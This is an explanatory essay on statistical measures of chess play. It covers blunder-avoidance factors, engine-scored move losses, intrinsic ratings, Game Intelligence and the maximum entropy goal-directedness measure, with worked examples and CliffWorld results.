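The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten blunders. The standard error of the natural logarithm of c is approximately the square root of 1/10 + 1/190, or 0.32. Dividing and multiplying 12.7 by e^(1.96 × 0.32), or about 1.9, gives a 95% range of 6.7 to 24. The player clearly avoids blunders better than chance and worse than the elite players in the 2016 study, but could easily match the amateurs' average of 15. It would take about 3,000 such positions to show a real difference between 12.7 and 15.

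Dangerous positions make the test more efficient. With the same avoidance factor and 200 positions at q = 0.9, the player would blunder about 83 times, and the 95% range would narrow to between 9.6 and 16.8. At q = 0.1 the player would blunder only once or twice, too few for a precise estimate. Positions are most informative when the player blunders about half the time, which happens when q = c/(1 + c). That is near 0.5 for a player close to random, but for an elite player it would take a position with about a hundred legal moves and only one good one.

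However, using only positions with one good move also has a problem, because in many of them that move may be obvious, for example when it is the only way to recapture a piece. Anderson and colleagues expected this to lower the blunder rate in such positions, but found that the rate generally kept rising with the number of blunders available. It is still sensible to include a range of q, so that the observer can check whether one value of c fits all of them.

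If a player makes no blunders, the best estimate of c is infinite, and the observer can report only a lower limit. For 200 positions with q = 0.4, the limit is about 44, because a player with a lower c would have less than a 5% chance of making no blunders.

When q varies between positions, the right way to estimate c is to calculate the predicted blunder rate for each position, add up the rates and find the value of c that makes the total equal the number of blunders observed. Putting the average q into the formula instead makes players look worse than they are. For example, a player with c = 15 who faces 100 positions with q = 0.1 and 100 with q = 0.7 should blunder about 0.7 times in the first hundred and 13.5 times in the second, or 14.2 times in all. Using the average q of 0.4 and the overall blunder rate of 14.2 in 200 gives c = 8.7 instead of 15.

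A random mover's overall mistake rate is the average of q over the positions, so a position with five legal moves should count as much as one with thirty. In Salant and Spenkuch's data, an average of 15.5 out of 20.6 legal moves kept the win. They conclude that players make mistakes at about a quarter of the random rate, which follows if the random rate is 1 − 15.5/20.6, or 25%. But that calculation gives more weight to positions with more legal moves. Their summary table, which weights all of a player's decisions equally, puts the average share of winning moves at 69%. A random mover would therefore make a mistake about 31% of the time, and the players' rate is closer to a fifth of that.

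The source of the positions also matters, because players help to create the positions in their own games. Salant and Spenkuch point out that very strong players may give checkmate before an endgame arises and that very weak ones seldom reach a winning endgame. A player who is good at steering towards safe positions would face a low q, and the avoidance factor would not reflect that skill. It is better to test every player on the same fixed set of positions. If only game records are available, the observer should treat moves from the same game as related evidence, because a player who has misunderstood an ending may blunder several times for one reason. The range around c will then be wider than the simple formula gives.

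### Two rooks against a king

A low chance of blundering on each move can still be ruinous over a whole ending. A commenter in *chess elo of random play* said that a random mover with two rooks is about 435 times more likely to lose a rook than to give checkmate. The commenter did not show the derivation, but a simple model produces the same number.

Of the 28 rook moves, 23 delay the outcome without affecting its odds. Of the other five, one makes progress, one undoes it and three lose a rook. Suppose that checkmate takes four steps of progress, and let h0, h1, h2, h3 and h4 be the chances, after zero to four steps, of giving checkmate before losing a rook.

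At the start there is no progress to undo, so four moves matter. One leads to the next step and three lose a rook. Hence h0 = h1/4, or h1 = 4h0. After one step, all five moves matter, so h1 = (h0 + h2)/5, which gives h2 = 5h1 − h0 = 19h0. The same rule gives

h3 = 5 × 19h0 − 4h0 = 91h0,

h4 = 5 × 91h0 − 19h0 = 436h0.

After four steps the game is over, so h4 = 1 and h0 = 1/436. The odds are 435 to 1 against checkmate.

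The exact match suggests that the commenter used this model or an equivalent one, but it does not show that four steps is the right number for chess. The odds would be 90 to 1 with three steps and 2,088 to 1 with five. The model also ignores the moves of White's king and assumes the same numbers of good and bad moves in every position. It treats Black's king as passive, although the commenter notes that the odds get even worse for White if Black's king hunts the rooks.

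Losing one rook is not necessarily a blunder, because a king and one rook can normally still force checkmate against a lone king, which leaves the minimax value unchanged. The 435 to 1 figure gives the odds of losing a rook before checkmate, not of throwing away the win. The danger is much greater with only one rook left. The commenter later counted 14 moves for the remaining rook and up to seven for White's king. When Black's king touches the rook diagonally, which the commenter estimates happens in about half of positions, four of the rook moves and all but two of the king moves lose the rook. With seven king moves available, that is 9 blunders out of 21 moves, so q = 0.43.

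The two-rook model still shows how an avoidance factor c affects play over many moves. Here the blunder is losing a rook, and the player otherwise moves at random. With c = 1, it gives checkmate before losing a rook once in 436 attempts. The chance rises to about 27% with c = 15 and about 76% with c = 100, so the random mover fails to give checkmate mostly because it gives its rooks away.

But avoiding blunders is not enough to win. A player in this model that never loses a rook but otherwise moves at random would take 250 moves on average to give checkmate. The rules let either player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so this player would usually fail to win. If the tablebase ignores the fifty-move rule, none of the player's moves count as blunders, so the player's avoidance factor is infinite.

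### Deciding which moves are blunders

Tablebases give the most reliable labels because they do not depend on anybody's judgement. Anderson and colleagues stopped at six pieces because the seven-piece tables of the time were proprietary and needed more than a hundred terabytes of storage. Revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man have since finished the first free seven-piece set, and Lichess' *Op1* announces tables for a large subset of practical eight-piece positions. However, a chess game starts with 32 pieces, so tablebases still do not cover most decisions.

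Tablebases differ in whether they account for the fifty-move rule. Salant and Spenkuch took the value of each move from the Syzygy tables, which account for the rule, and its depth from the Nalimov tables, which do not. Anderson and colleagues judged that the rule made almost no difference to their results. It could matter more for a weak player who tends to move without making progress, like the one with the two rooks.

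Outside the tablebases, an observer has to rely on an engine, which estimates the value of a position in pawns. These estimates can't establish for certain whether a move changes the result, so the observer has to decide how large a drop counts as a blunder. *A Chess Firewall at Zero* (2016) uses 1.50 pawns. It also distinguishes moves that look like blunders when the engine searches 5, 10, 15 or 20 half-moves ahead, since a shallow search is enough to reveal the loss of a queen but not a subtle mistake. Both b and q can therefore change with search depth. The observer must use the same engine, depth and threshold for the moves a player chose and the moves the player rejected.

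Lichess sets its threshold by winning chances instead. Someone in the forum thread *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?* quotes the formula from its source code:

winning chances = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.004 × evaluation)) − 1,

where the evaluation is in hundredths of a pawn. A drop of 0.3 is a blunder. A comment under Lichess' *Blind mode tutorial* gives a fall from 80% to 50% as an example, but that doesn't fit the formula, whose scale runs from −1 to 1. A drop of 0.3 on this scale is only 15 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%.

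This threshold corresponds to a drop of about 1.55 pawns in an equal position, almost the same as the fixed 1.50 in *A Chess Firewall at Zero*, and to a drop of six pawns for a player who is ten ahead. Going from ten pawns ahead to eight is a blunder under the fixed threshold but not even an inaccuracy under the Lichess formula. The formula seems closer to the minimax definition in this case, since a player eight pawns ahead is almost certainly still winning. An observer can check how much the choice matters by calculating c with several thresholds. If the order of two players changes, the data don't show which of them avoids blunders better.

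According to its help page, *How are moves classified?*, Chess.com also uses the player's rating, along with the engine's evaluation, to estimate the player's chance of winning. This may be good for teaching, but it is a bad basis for an avoidance factor. The same move could be a blunder for one player and not for another, so the labels would already include part of the difference in skill.

The comparison should exclude positions where no blunder is possible, either because every legal move leads to the same result or because there is only one legal move. If the player with 10 blunders in 200 positions also played 800 moves in positions like these, the raw blunder rate would fall from 5% to 1% without any improvement in play. Averaging q over all 1,000 positions doesn't correct for this, since it gives c = 8.6 instead of 12.7. Engine labels create many such positions when one side is far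 ahead because, as Lichess says of its accuracy score, most moves then barely change the winning chances.

Leaving out lost positions discards some evidence about the player's goal. A player who sets traps in a lost position is probably trying harder than one who walks into checkmate, but neither can blunder because the position is already lost. A blunder count also misses the difference between two safe moves in a drawn position when only one of them makes the game difficult for the opponent. Graded move values can capture some of these differences.

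Blunders also differ in severity, but the formula treats turning a win into a draw and turning it into a loss as the same mistake, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. Across all the decisions that Salant and Spenkuch studied, the Lichess players chose about one in 16 of the available winning moves, one in 74 of the drawing moves and one in 219 of the losing moves. They may have cared more about avoiding a loss than a draw, or losing moves may have been easier to recognise.

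The solution is to estimate two avoidance factors for winning positions, one for moves that only draw and one for moves that lose. This is especially important if the player may have a goal other than winning. For example, a player might want only to avoid losing. In a position with 15 winning moves, four drawing moves and one losing move, it would pick at random among the 19 winning and drawing moves. Its single avoidance factor would be 1.25, barely above the random mover's, even though it pursues its goal perfectly. With separate factors, it would score 1 for drawing moves and infinity for the losing one.

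## Scoring every move with a chess engine

Tablebases cover only positions with few pieces, and blunder counts don't distinguish between safe moves. In positions with more pieces, an observer can have a strong engine estimate the value of each legal move, usually in pawns, and score the player's move by how much worse it is than the best one. If the best move is worth +0.8 and the player chooses one worth +0.3, the loss is 0.5 pawns. The *average loss* is the total of these losses divided by the number of moves.

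Scoring every move provides far more data per game than recording only the result. A professional might play only 50 games in a year, but Regan and Biswas estimate in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* that these contain about 1,500 significant decisions. Scoring moves also avoids giving players credit for their opponents' blunders.

### How much there was to lose

Average loss means little on its own because it depends on the positions a player faces. In a quiet position most moves may be within 0.2 pawns of the best, while in a sharp one most may lose a piece. Regan and Biswas raise this objection to an earlier comparison of world champions by Guid and Bratko, which averaged each champion's losses over that champion's own positions.

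An observer can calculate the baseline from the engine's values without playing any games, because a random mover's expected loss in a position is the average loss of all the legal moves. Suppose a random mover would lose 2.4 pawns a move on average and the player loses 0.6 in the same positions. The player avoids 1 − 0.6/2.4, or 75%, of the random mover's loss. If a second player loses 0.3 pawns a move in quieter positions where a random mover would lose 0.6, that player avoids only 50%, despite losing half as much per move as the first.

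A few terrible moves can dominate this percentage. In a position with 30 legal moves, one might be best, 24 might lose 0.3 pawns each, and five might lose the queen, worth nine pawns. The random mover then loses 1.74 pawns on average. A player who avoids losing the queen but otherwise picks at random loses 0.29 on average, avoiding 83% of the random loss. The percentage is therefore good for showing that a player does better than chance, but it leaves little room to separate a careful beginner from a master. To compare those two, the observer should give both the same positions or use a model that predicts how each would choose in positions they never met.

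### From move values to probabilities

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, built such a model. Its only information about a move is the gap δ between that move's value and the best move's value. The gap gives each move a weight,

u = exp(−(δ/s)^κ).

The best move has a weight of 1. The parameter s, the player's *sensitivity*, is the gap at which the weight falls to about 0.37, so a player with a smaller s notices smaller differences. The parameter κ is the player's *consistency*, and a higher value makes large errors rarer. Regan and Haworth write κ as c and call it competence. If s is very large, every weight is close to 1 and the player moves at random. No values of s and κ can make a worse move more likely than a better one, so the model cannot describe an anti-optimal player.

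There are two natural ways to turn weights into probabilities. Under *shares*, a move's probability is the best move's probability multiplied by the move's weight, u. Under *powers*, it is the best move's probability raised to the power 1/u. In either case the probabilities must add up to 1, which determines the probability of the best move.

If a position has two legal moves, the worse one has δ = s, and κ = 1, then the worse move has a weight of 1/e, or 0.368. With shares, the better move has a probability of 1/1.368 = 0.731 and the worse one 0.269. With powers, the better move's probability p satisfies p + p^2.718 = 1, so p is about 0.667 and the worse move's probability is about 0.333.

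The two forms differ more when there are more than two moves to choose from. If a third move ties with the best, powers give each good move a probability of about 0.44 and the inferior one 0.11, so the odds of a given good move over the inferior one rise from 2:1 to 4:1. Under shares, those odds stay at 2.7:1 however many good moves there are.

Regan and Haworth list both forms. Their February 2011 draft describes the fitting in terms of shares, but Regan and Biswas give the power form as the defining equation of both papers. Using the 2011 values of s and κ in the power formula is therefore risky, although comparisons among those values should still hold.

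Regan's later essay *London Calling* (2018) tested the two forms on 10,289 moves from an 1883 London tournament. With κ fixed at 1, shares are a soft-optimal policy, which picks each move with probability proportional to exp(β times the move's value), where β is 1/s. Regan fitted every version to match how often the players chose the engine's first move, and used the average loss to fit κ when κ could vary.

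| Move chosen | Players | Shares, κ = 1 | Shares, κ fitted | Powers, κ fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 47.3% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Second-best | 16.9% | 13.8% | 10.9% | 17.4% |
| Third-best | 9.3% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| Tenth-best | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The shares model with κ = 1 also predicted an average loss of 0.145 pawns, but the players lost 0.270. Letting κ vary corrected the average loss but made the prediction for the second-best move worse. The powers model fit much better with the same number of parameters. *London Calling* reports the same pattern in every other tournament Regan tried.

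The power form is less accurate for large errors. It predicted about 69 errors of four pawns or more, but the players made 35. This is partly because of obvious moves. If a player makes an obvious recapture 99% of the time, the power form needs an exponent above 900 to give an absurd alternative a probability of one in 10,000. This weakness matters more for a weak player than for a master, because large errors make up more of a weak player's record.

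### Intrinsic ratings and inflation

Regan and Haworth fitted the model separately to players in narrow rating bands, usually within 10 points of 2700, 2600 and so on. Each set of games contained between 5,000 and about 25,000 moves. The engine Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 legal moves in each position. They skipped the first eight moves of every game, which players often know by heart.

To find s and κ, they laid each position's predicted probabilities end to end, from best move to worst, so that each move occupied a stretch of the line from 0 to 1. If the model is right, the moves people played should fall in the first 30% of the line 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. They chose the values of s and κ that came closest to this.

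In the games from 2006–2009, players rated 2700 chose the engine's first move 56.3% of the time and lost an average of 0.056 pawns per move, after a correction that shrinks losses in lopsided positions. Players rated 1600 chose it 42.9% of the time and lost 0.137. From the 2700 band to the 1600 band, s rose from 0.080 to 0.168 and κ fell from 0.513 to 0.436. However, players rated 1900 lost slightly more than those rated 1800.

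The same fits can test whether ratings have inflated. If they had, a player rated 2500 in the 2000s would choose moves like a lower-rated player of the 1970s and have a larger s than a 2500 player of that time. The fitted values of s were:

| Rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| 2500 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| 2400 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
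| 2300 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.111 |

Averaged over the four bands, s was 0.001 lower in the latest period than in the earliest. In the 1970s data, s changes by about 0.01 for every 100 rating points, so the difference corresponds to only about 10 points. Regan and Haworth conclude that there was little or no inflation and perhaps some deflation.

Players in the 2000s could prepare their openings with engines, and such preparation often runs past move eight. This would make their moves look better than their unaided play and could hide some rating inflation. The data also end in 2009. FIDE, the international chess federation, made a one-time correction to its ratings in March 2024, so the old conversion from moves to ratings may no longer hold.

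Regan and Biswas turn the parameters into an *intrinsic rating*, which measures the moves on the Elo scale without using the results. They fit s and κ to a player's moves, then calculate how much a player with those parameters should lose on average in one fixed set of positions from world championship events. The last step is a straight line:

intrinsic rating = 3475 − 13,896 × expected average loss.

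For example, an expected loss of 0.0561 gives a rating of 2695. The method applies every player's parameters to the same positions, so someone who happened to play quiet games gains no advantage.

As a check, Regan and Biswas applied the method to 21,397 moves from the world championship matches of 1972 to 2012. The players' average rating was 2730, and their intrinsic rating was 2728, plus or minus about 28 points. This is a good result, since the formula came from tournament games at mostly lower levels. The method is much less precise for one player in one match. Vladimir Kramnik, rated 2772, got an intrinsic rating of 2534 for his 274 moves in the 2008 match, with a range from 2246 to 2821.

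The separate parameters can hint at differences in style. Anatoly Karpov, famous for strategic play, and Mikhail Tal, famous for wild attacks, shared first place at a tournament in Montreal in 1979. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) reports a smaller s for Karpov (0.016 against 0.026) and a higher κ for Tal (0.365 against 0.307), which fits their reputations. But their intrinsic ratings, 2625 for Karpov and 2730 for Tal, had error margins of 155 and 185 points, so one tournament is weak evidence for a difference in style.

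The intrinsic rating is a poor scale for players whose moves are close to random. Its formula is a line fitted to players rated between 2200 and 2700, and nothing supports extending it to such weak play. The line reaches zero at an expected loss of 0.25 corrected pawns a move. A random mover regularly leaves pieces to be taken, so it would almost certainly lose more than that and get a negative rating. The share of random loss avoided is a more useful measure for these players.

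### Combining mistakes with results

Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, proposes a score that uses both the moves and the result. It converts the engine's value of each position into an expected score between 0 and 1, based on how Stockfish's games against itself turned out. A player's *game point loss* is the total expected score that the player's moves gave up during the game. The raw score is

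result − game point loss.

A flawless draw and a win with losses of 0.5 therefore both get a raw score of 0.5. Ismail rescales the raw score as 157.57 + 18.55 × raw score and calls the result *Game Intelligence*. Scores for players on Lichess then have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as on an IQ test.

Bobby Fischer, Magnus Carlsen and Garry Kasparov had the highest average score in elite games, 157 each. Fischer had the largest game point loss of the three, 0.75 against 0.66 for Carlsen and 0.71 for Kasparov. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors, but his opponents may have been weaker. Ismail adjusted ordinary players' scores for their opponents' ratings but did not adjust the grandmasters' scores, because ratings had supposedly inflated since the 1970s. Regan and Haworth found no such inflation.

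The opponent matters to this score in a less obvious way. Suppose a game starts level, at an expected score of 0.5, and the engine's values are perfectly consistent from move to move. Each of the player's mistakes lowers the expected score and each of the opponent's raises it, until it reaches the result. The result is therefore 0.5 − own losses + opponent's losses, and

raw score = 0.5 − 2 × own losses + opponent's losses.

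A random mover would get a Game Intelligence of about 148 against a flawless opponent rated 2800, far above the average Lichess player's 100. It would soon reach a hopeless position, where further blunders lose no expected score. Its losses would total only 0.5, because the opponent never gives any expected score back. The adjustment for opponents changes nothing at a rating of 2800, so its raw score would be −0.5. Average players lose about 1.97 points a game because they and their opponents keep giving the advantage back to each other.

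Game Intelligence may still be a reasonable way to compare grandmasters who play each other. It cannot show how much better a player is than a random mover unless the random mover faces similar opponents, and even then the score depends on the opponents' mistakes as well as the player's.

### The engine as referee

An engine's values are estimates, and a strong enough player will expose their errors. When engines play each other, Ismail measures each engine's losses using its opponent's evaluations before and after each move. The best version of Stockfish had an average game point loss of −0.29, which means its opponents had undervalued its moves. Perfect evaluations would never produce a negative loss, because no move can raise the true value of a position.

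Regan's seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), report that at the search depths he uses, major engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time and play at roughly a 3100 to 3200 level. He warns that rating estimates above 3100 need other evidence. The intrinsic rating formula gives a player with no losses a rating of 3475. This figure more likely marks roughly where Rybka 3 can no longer find mistakes than the rating of perfect play, because Regan lists Stockfish 16 at 3544, though engine ratings come from a different pool. For judging a club player, an engine of this strength is more than adequate on average, but it can still be wrong about a particular move.

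Engine values also change as the search gets deeper. In the 2008 world championship match, Kramnik made a losing capture on d4 with his knight. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) reports that Stockfish 6's values for the capture favoured Kramnik at depths 9 to 14. The search did not reach Viswanathan Anand's winning reply, five moves later, until depth 15. An observer who stopped the engine at depth 12 would have recorded the losing capture as a good move.

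Players rated 2700 found the best move about 70% of the time when its value rose little as the engine searched deeper, but only 30% of the time when its value rose a lot. Two positions with identical final values can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, which the basic model leaves out. Regan has since added a third parameter to account for values at lower depths.

Lopsided positions distort losses because a pawn matters less to a player who is far ahead. Regan and Haworth found that in many kinds of event the same players' average loss was 60–70% higher when they were half a pawn ahead than when the position was even. They doubted that people suddenly played that much worse, so they scaled the losses down. In Regan and Biswas's version, each small slice of a loss is multiplied by 1/(1 + |v|), where v is the position's value in pawns. Dropping from an even position to one pawn behind counts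 as 0.69, and dropping from five pawns ahead to four counts as 0.18.

The correction makes players easier to compare, but it could also remove a real effect. If players relax once they are ahead, some of the extra loss comes from reduced effort, which an observer may want to detect. Regan and Haworth also discard positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead. This could remove most of a weak player's game, so it is better to start the player from a prepared set of balanced positions.

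Average loss also penalises good traps. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safe move has an expected score of 0.5. A trap has an expected score of 0.3 against the best reply, but this opponent misses that reply so often that the trap averages 0.65 in practice. A player trying to win should set the trap, but the engine will record a loss of 0.2.

Game Intelligence only partly solves this. The trap's expected raw score is 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, still below the safe move's 0.5. Ismail calls a score gaming-proof if players cannot raise it by choosing moves they believe are worse. Ismail proves that this holds when the player expects the preferred move to gain at least as much as the engine will record as a loss. Here the gain is 0.15 and the loss is 0.2, so a player who cared about the score would avoid the trap.

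An observer cannot reliably recognise a trap by how deep the engine must search to refute it. *Depth of Satisficing* found that stronger players' mistakes generally take greater depth to expose, so an expert's honest oversight can look the same as a deliberate trap. Testing the player against different opponents is more informative, because someone setting traps has a reason to stop when the opponent is an engine that will not fall for them.

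## Testing whether a goal predicts the moves better than chance

Blunder counts and average losses both assume that the player is trying to win. An observer who is unsure of that needs to test it against the moves. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure from MacDermott and colleagues, does this by comparing how well the goal predicts the moves with how well uniform guessing does.

The claim that a player wants to win is too vague to predict an imperfect player's moves. If it meant that the player always plays perfectly, a single blunder would refute it. MEG therefore makes one prediction for each level of success the player could have, and keeps the one that best fits the player's moves.

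### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

In the simplest example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse starts in the middle of a row with cheese at one end. It can tell which side the cheese is on and moves once. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the observer finds the most random policy that achieves it. Here, each of these policies goes towards the cheese with a fixed probability, the same on both sides. The observer then scores each policy by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. MEG is the highest of these scores minus the score of the uniform policy.

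| Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Score | Score minus uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (uniform) | −0.69 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90% | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 99% | −0.93 | −0.24 |

The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, because the best prediction is then certain and scores 0. A single trip by the 80% mouse is weak evidence of a goal, but over 20 independent trips, its behaviour would typically be about 47 times as probable under the best policy as under guessing.

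The prediction uses the most random policy at each level of success so that the goal doesn't get credit for unrelated habits. Suppose a chess player finds a good move 80% of the time and otherwise always makes the same blunder. The goal of winning may explain the good moves but not the choice of blunder, so the prediction spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all the equally bad moves.

### Soft-optimal policies and β

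For a single decision, all of these policies are soft-optimal, which means that, like Regan's shares model with κ = 1, they pick each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. When it is large and positive, the policy nearly always picks the best action, and when it is negative, the policy favours worse ones. The mouse's two options differ in utility by 2, so its odds of 4 to 1 equal exp(2β), which makes β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

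When a player makes several decisions in a row, the value of an action also depends on what comes later. The observer works backwards from the last decision, using

value of an action = expected immediate utility + soft value of the next situation,

soft value = (1/β) × ln(sum of exp(β × value) over the available actions).

The soft value is the average value of the soft-optimal policy's choice plus a bonus for keeping that choice random. As β grows, the bonus shrinks toward zero and the soft value approaches the value of the best action.

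The algorithm for a known goal then adjusts β until the prediction fits:

1. Choose a starting β and calculate the soft-optimal policy.
2. Subtract that policy's average utility from the player's.
3. Raise β if the difference is positive and lower it if the difference is negative, in proportion to its size.
4. Repeat until β settles, then subtract the uniform policy's score from the final policy's.

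If the observer starts the 80% mouse at β = 0, the player's average utility is 0.6 and the policy's is 0. With a step size of 1, β rises to 0.6, then 0.663, 0.683 and 0.689, approaching 0.693. The predictive score has only one peak, so the search cannot settle on a false one. At the peak, the policy's average utility equals the player's. For a perfect player, β keeps rising indefinitely, but the score approaches a finite limit.

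An observer who has only a record of choices can estimate the score by averaging over the record. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but it is slightly too high on average if the observer fits β to the same choices. Over ten trips, a mouse that moves at random will usually go either toward the cheese or away from it somewhat more often, and the fitted β will reflect that imbalance. The mouse's estimated score will average about 0.05 nats per trip, although its true score is 0. With N choices, the excess is roughly 1/(2N) nats per choice, so it hardly matters in a long record. By the usual large-sample test, a total score above 1.92 nats over the whole record would be significant at the 5% level for one goal chosen in advance.

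### Blunders as evidence of a goal

The avoidance factor c, which compares the chance of picking a given safe move with that of picking a given blunder, turns out to be a disguised β. MacDermott and colleagues do not make this connection, but it takes only a few lines to derive. Treat each move as a separate decision, and give every non-blunder a value of 1 and every blunder a value of 0. A soft-optimal policy then gives each non-blunder a weight of exp(β) and each blunder a weight of 1. A given non-blunder is therefore exp(β) times as likely as a given blunder, so

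β = ln c.

If a player blunders at rate r in positions with blunder share q, the predicted probability of each blunder is r/q times what it would be under uniform choice. For each non-blunder it is (1 − r)/(1 − q) times. Hence

MEG per move = (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) + r × ln(r/q).

With a 5% blunder rate at q = 0.4, c is about 12.7 and β is about 2.54. The score is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.6) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.4), or 0.33 nats a move. Over the 200 positions in the earlier example, the total is about 67 nats, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

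The same player can have very different scores in different positions. The following figures use the avoidance factors of 15 and 100 from Anderson and colleagues' study of amateur and elite players:

| Blunder share q | Amateurs (β = 2.71) | Elite players (β = 4.61) | A player who never blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.84 | 2.30 |

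Amateurs have a higher MEG at q = 0.9 than elite players do at q = 0.5, because avoiding a blunder is stronger evidence when nearly every available move is a blunder. β is therefore better for comparing players across different positions, while MEG measures how much evidence the moves provide. When q varies, the observer should fit one β to all the positions. The algorithm's stopping rule then amounts to matching the total number of blunders, as in the earlier method for estimating c.

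MEG can also compare two objectives. The earlier player who wants only to avoid losing picks at random among 15 winning and four drawing moves, and never plays the one losing move. For this player, the goal of winning scores only 0.004 nats a move, whereas the goal of not losing scores ln(20/19), or 0.051, the most a flawless player could score for that goal in this position. Over 200 such positions, the totals would be about 0.9 and 10 nats, so the data would clearly favour the goal of not losing.

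Treating moves separately is a simplification, because a true soft-optimal player would allow for its own later mistakes. It would prefer a quick checkmate to a win that needs 40 accurate moves, even though both have the same minimax value. Applying MEG to a whole game is also complicated, because the formal definition gives each decision a fixed list of options, while the number of legal moves changes from position to position. If the list could vary, the most random policy would steer towards positions with many legal moves, since they allow more randomness.

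### Scale, limits and influence

MEG does not depend on the units of utility. Scoring a win, draw and loss as 1, 0.5 and 0 gives the same result as 1, 0 and −1, because the fitted β halves when the gaps double. Scoring them as 3, 1 and 0 is a different hypothesis, since a draw is then worth less than half a win.

Fixing β at 1 would lose this property, because doubling the utilities would then change a mouse's predictive score even though its behaviour stayed the same. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, the score for a mouse that always goes to the cheese would improve from −0.13 to −0.018. The score for the 80% mouse would worsen from −0.53 to −0.82, which is below the score for guessing.

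The score for one decision lies between 0 and ln n, where n is the number of options, and the scores add up over a sequence of decisions. A uniform policy gets 0. A policy gets the maximum if it is the only optimal or the only anti-optimal policy, although β is negative in the second case.

A player also gets 0 for any goal it cannot affect. For example, chess moves cannot affect whether it rains, so no series of moves can be evidence that the player was trying to make it rain.

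### Searching for an unknown goal

Sometimes the observer suspects that a player has a goal but doesn't know which. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to a class of possible utility functions by taking the highest score in the class. If the mouse's goal can depend only on whether it gets the cheese, the candidates are effectively wanting the cheese, wanting to miss it and not caring.

For larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function. The algorithm adjusts the network and β together, comparing the player's behaviour with that of the current soft-optimal policy after each change. It may stop at a goal that scores higher than similar goals without being the best in the class, so the result is a lower bound on the class's highest score.

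The score depends heavily on which class of utility functions is considered. If a utility function can depend directly on the player's own actions, any deterministic player gets the maximum score, because the goal of making exactly those moves always fits. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. They instead restrict the candidates to functions of chosen outcomes. If the player follows instructions, the candidate functions must also take the instruction as an input, because the goal changes with it.

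A theorem in the same paper limits how far ahead the observer has to look. If the moves can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, and the class contains every utility function of each outcome, then the nearer outcome scores at least as high as the distant one. In chess, moves affect the result only through the positions they lead to, so a player who appears directed towards winning must appear at least as directed towards certain positions. This makes it easier to detect that a player has a goal but harder to tell whether the positions are the goal or only a means to it.

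### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares between them. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. Wind blows the player up an extra square with probability 0.3, so the shortest route is dangerous.

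In one experiment, the player made the best move except for a share of random moves, which ranged from 10% to 90%.

| Share of random moves | MEG for the stated goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as play becomes more random, apart from tiny differences at the bottom. More surprisingly, at 10% noise the stated goal scores less than a tenth as high as the best goal found, although the player was built to pursue the stated goal.

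This is probably because a soft-optimal policy makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas this player's mistakes don't depend on how serious they are. β has to be low to account for an occasional step off the cliff, and the policy then predicts too many mistakes everywhere else. The search can avoid this by finding a utility function in which stepping off the cliff is less bad. A low score for a stated goal can therefore mean that the model of mistakes is wrong, and the best-fitting goal may not be the player's own.

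The other experiment used optimal players and made the goal easier by extending it from one square to as many as four.

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the stated goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the stated goal falls by about half, because more policies do well when the goal is easy, which makes doing well weaker evidence of trying. MacDermott and colleagues say the score decreases as goals get easier, which is right overall, but it rises between lengths three and four. The search score stays high because the optimal player heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its moves better than the stated goal does.

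For the one-square goal, the search scored slightly lower than the stated goal (34.3, with a margin of 2.6, against 37.8). A search that could represent the stated goal and always found the best candidate would score at least as high, so the algorithm probably fell short of the true maximum.

### When several moves are equally good

MEG cannot fall below zero, because the observer keeps the best candidate and the uniform policy is always among the candidates. The uniform policy qualifies because it is the most random way of achieving its own average utility. Other candidates can score far below guessing if they make confident predictions that turn out wrong, since the logarithm of a very small probability is a very large negative number. The 99% prediction for the 80% mouse scores below guessing for this reason.

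MEG's definition allows policies with any level of success, and the best prediction turns out to be one that matches the player's average utility. MEG can therefore seem to compare the player only with equally successful policies, which would be an arbitrary restriction if the definition imposed it.

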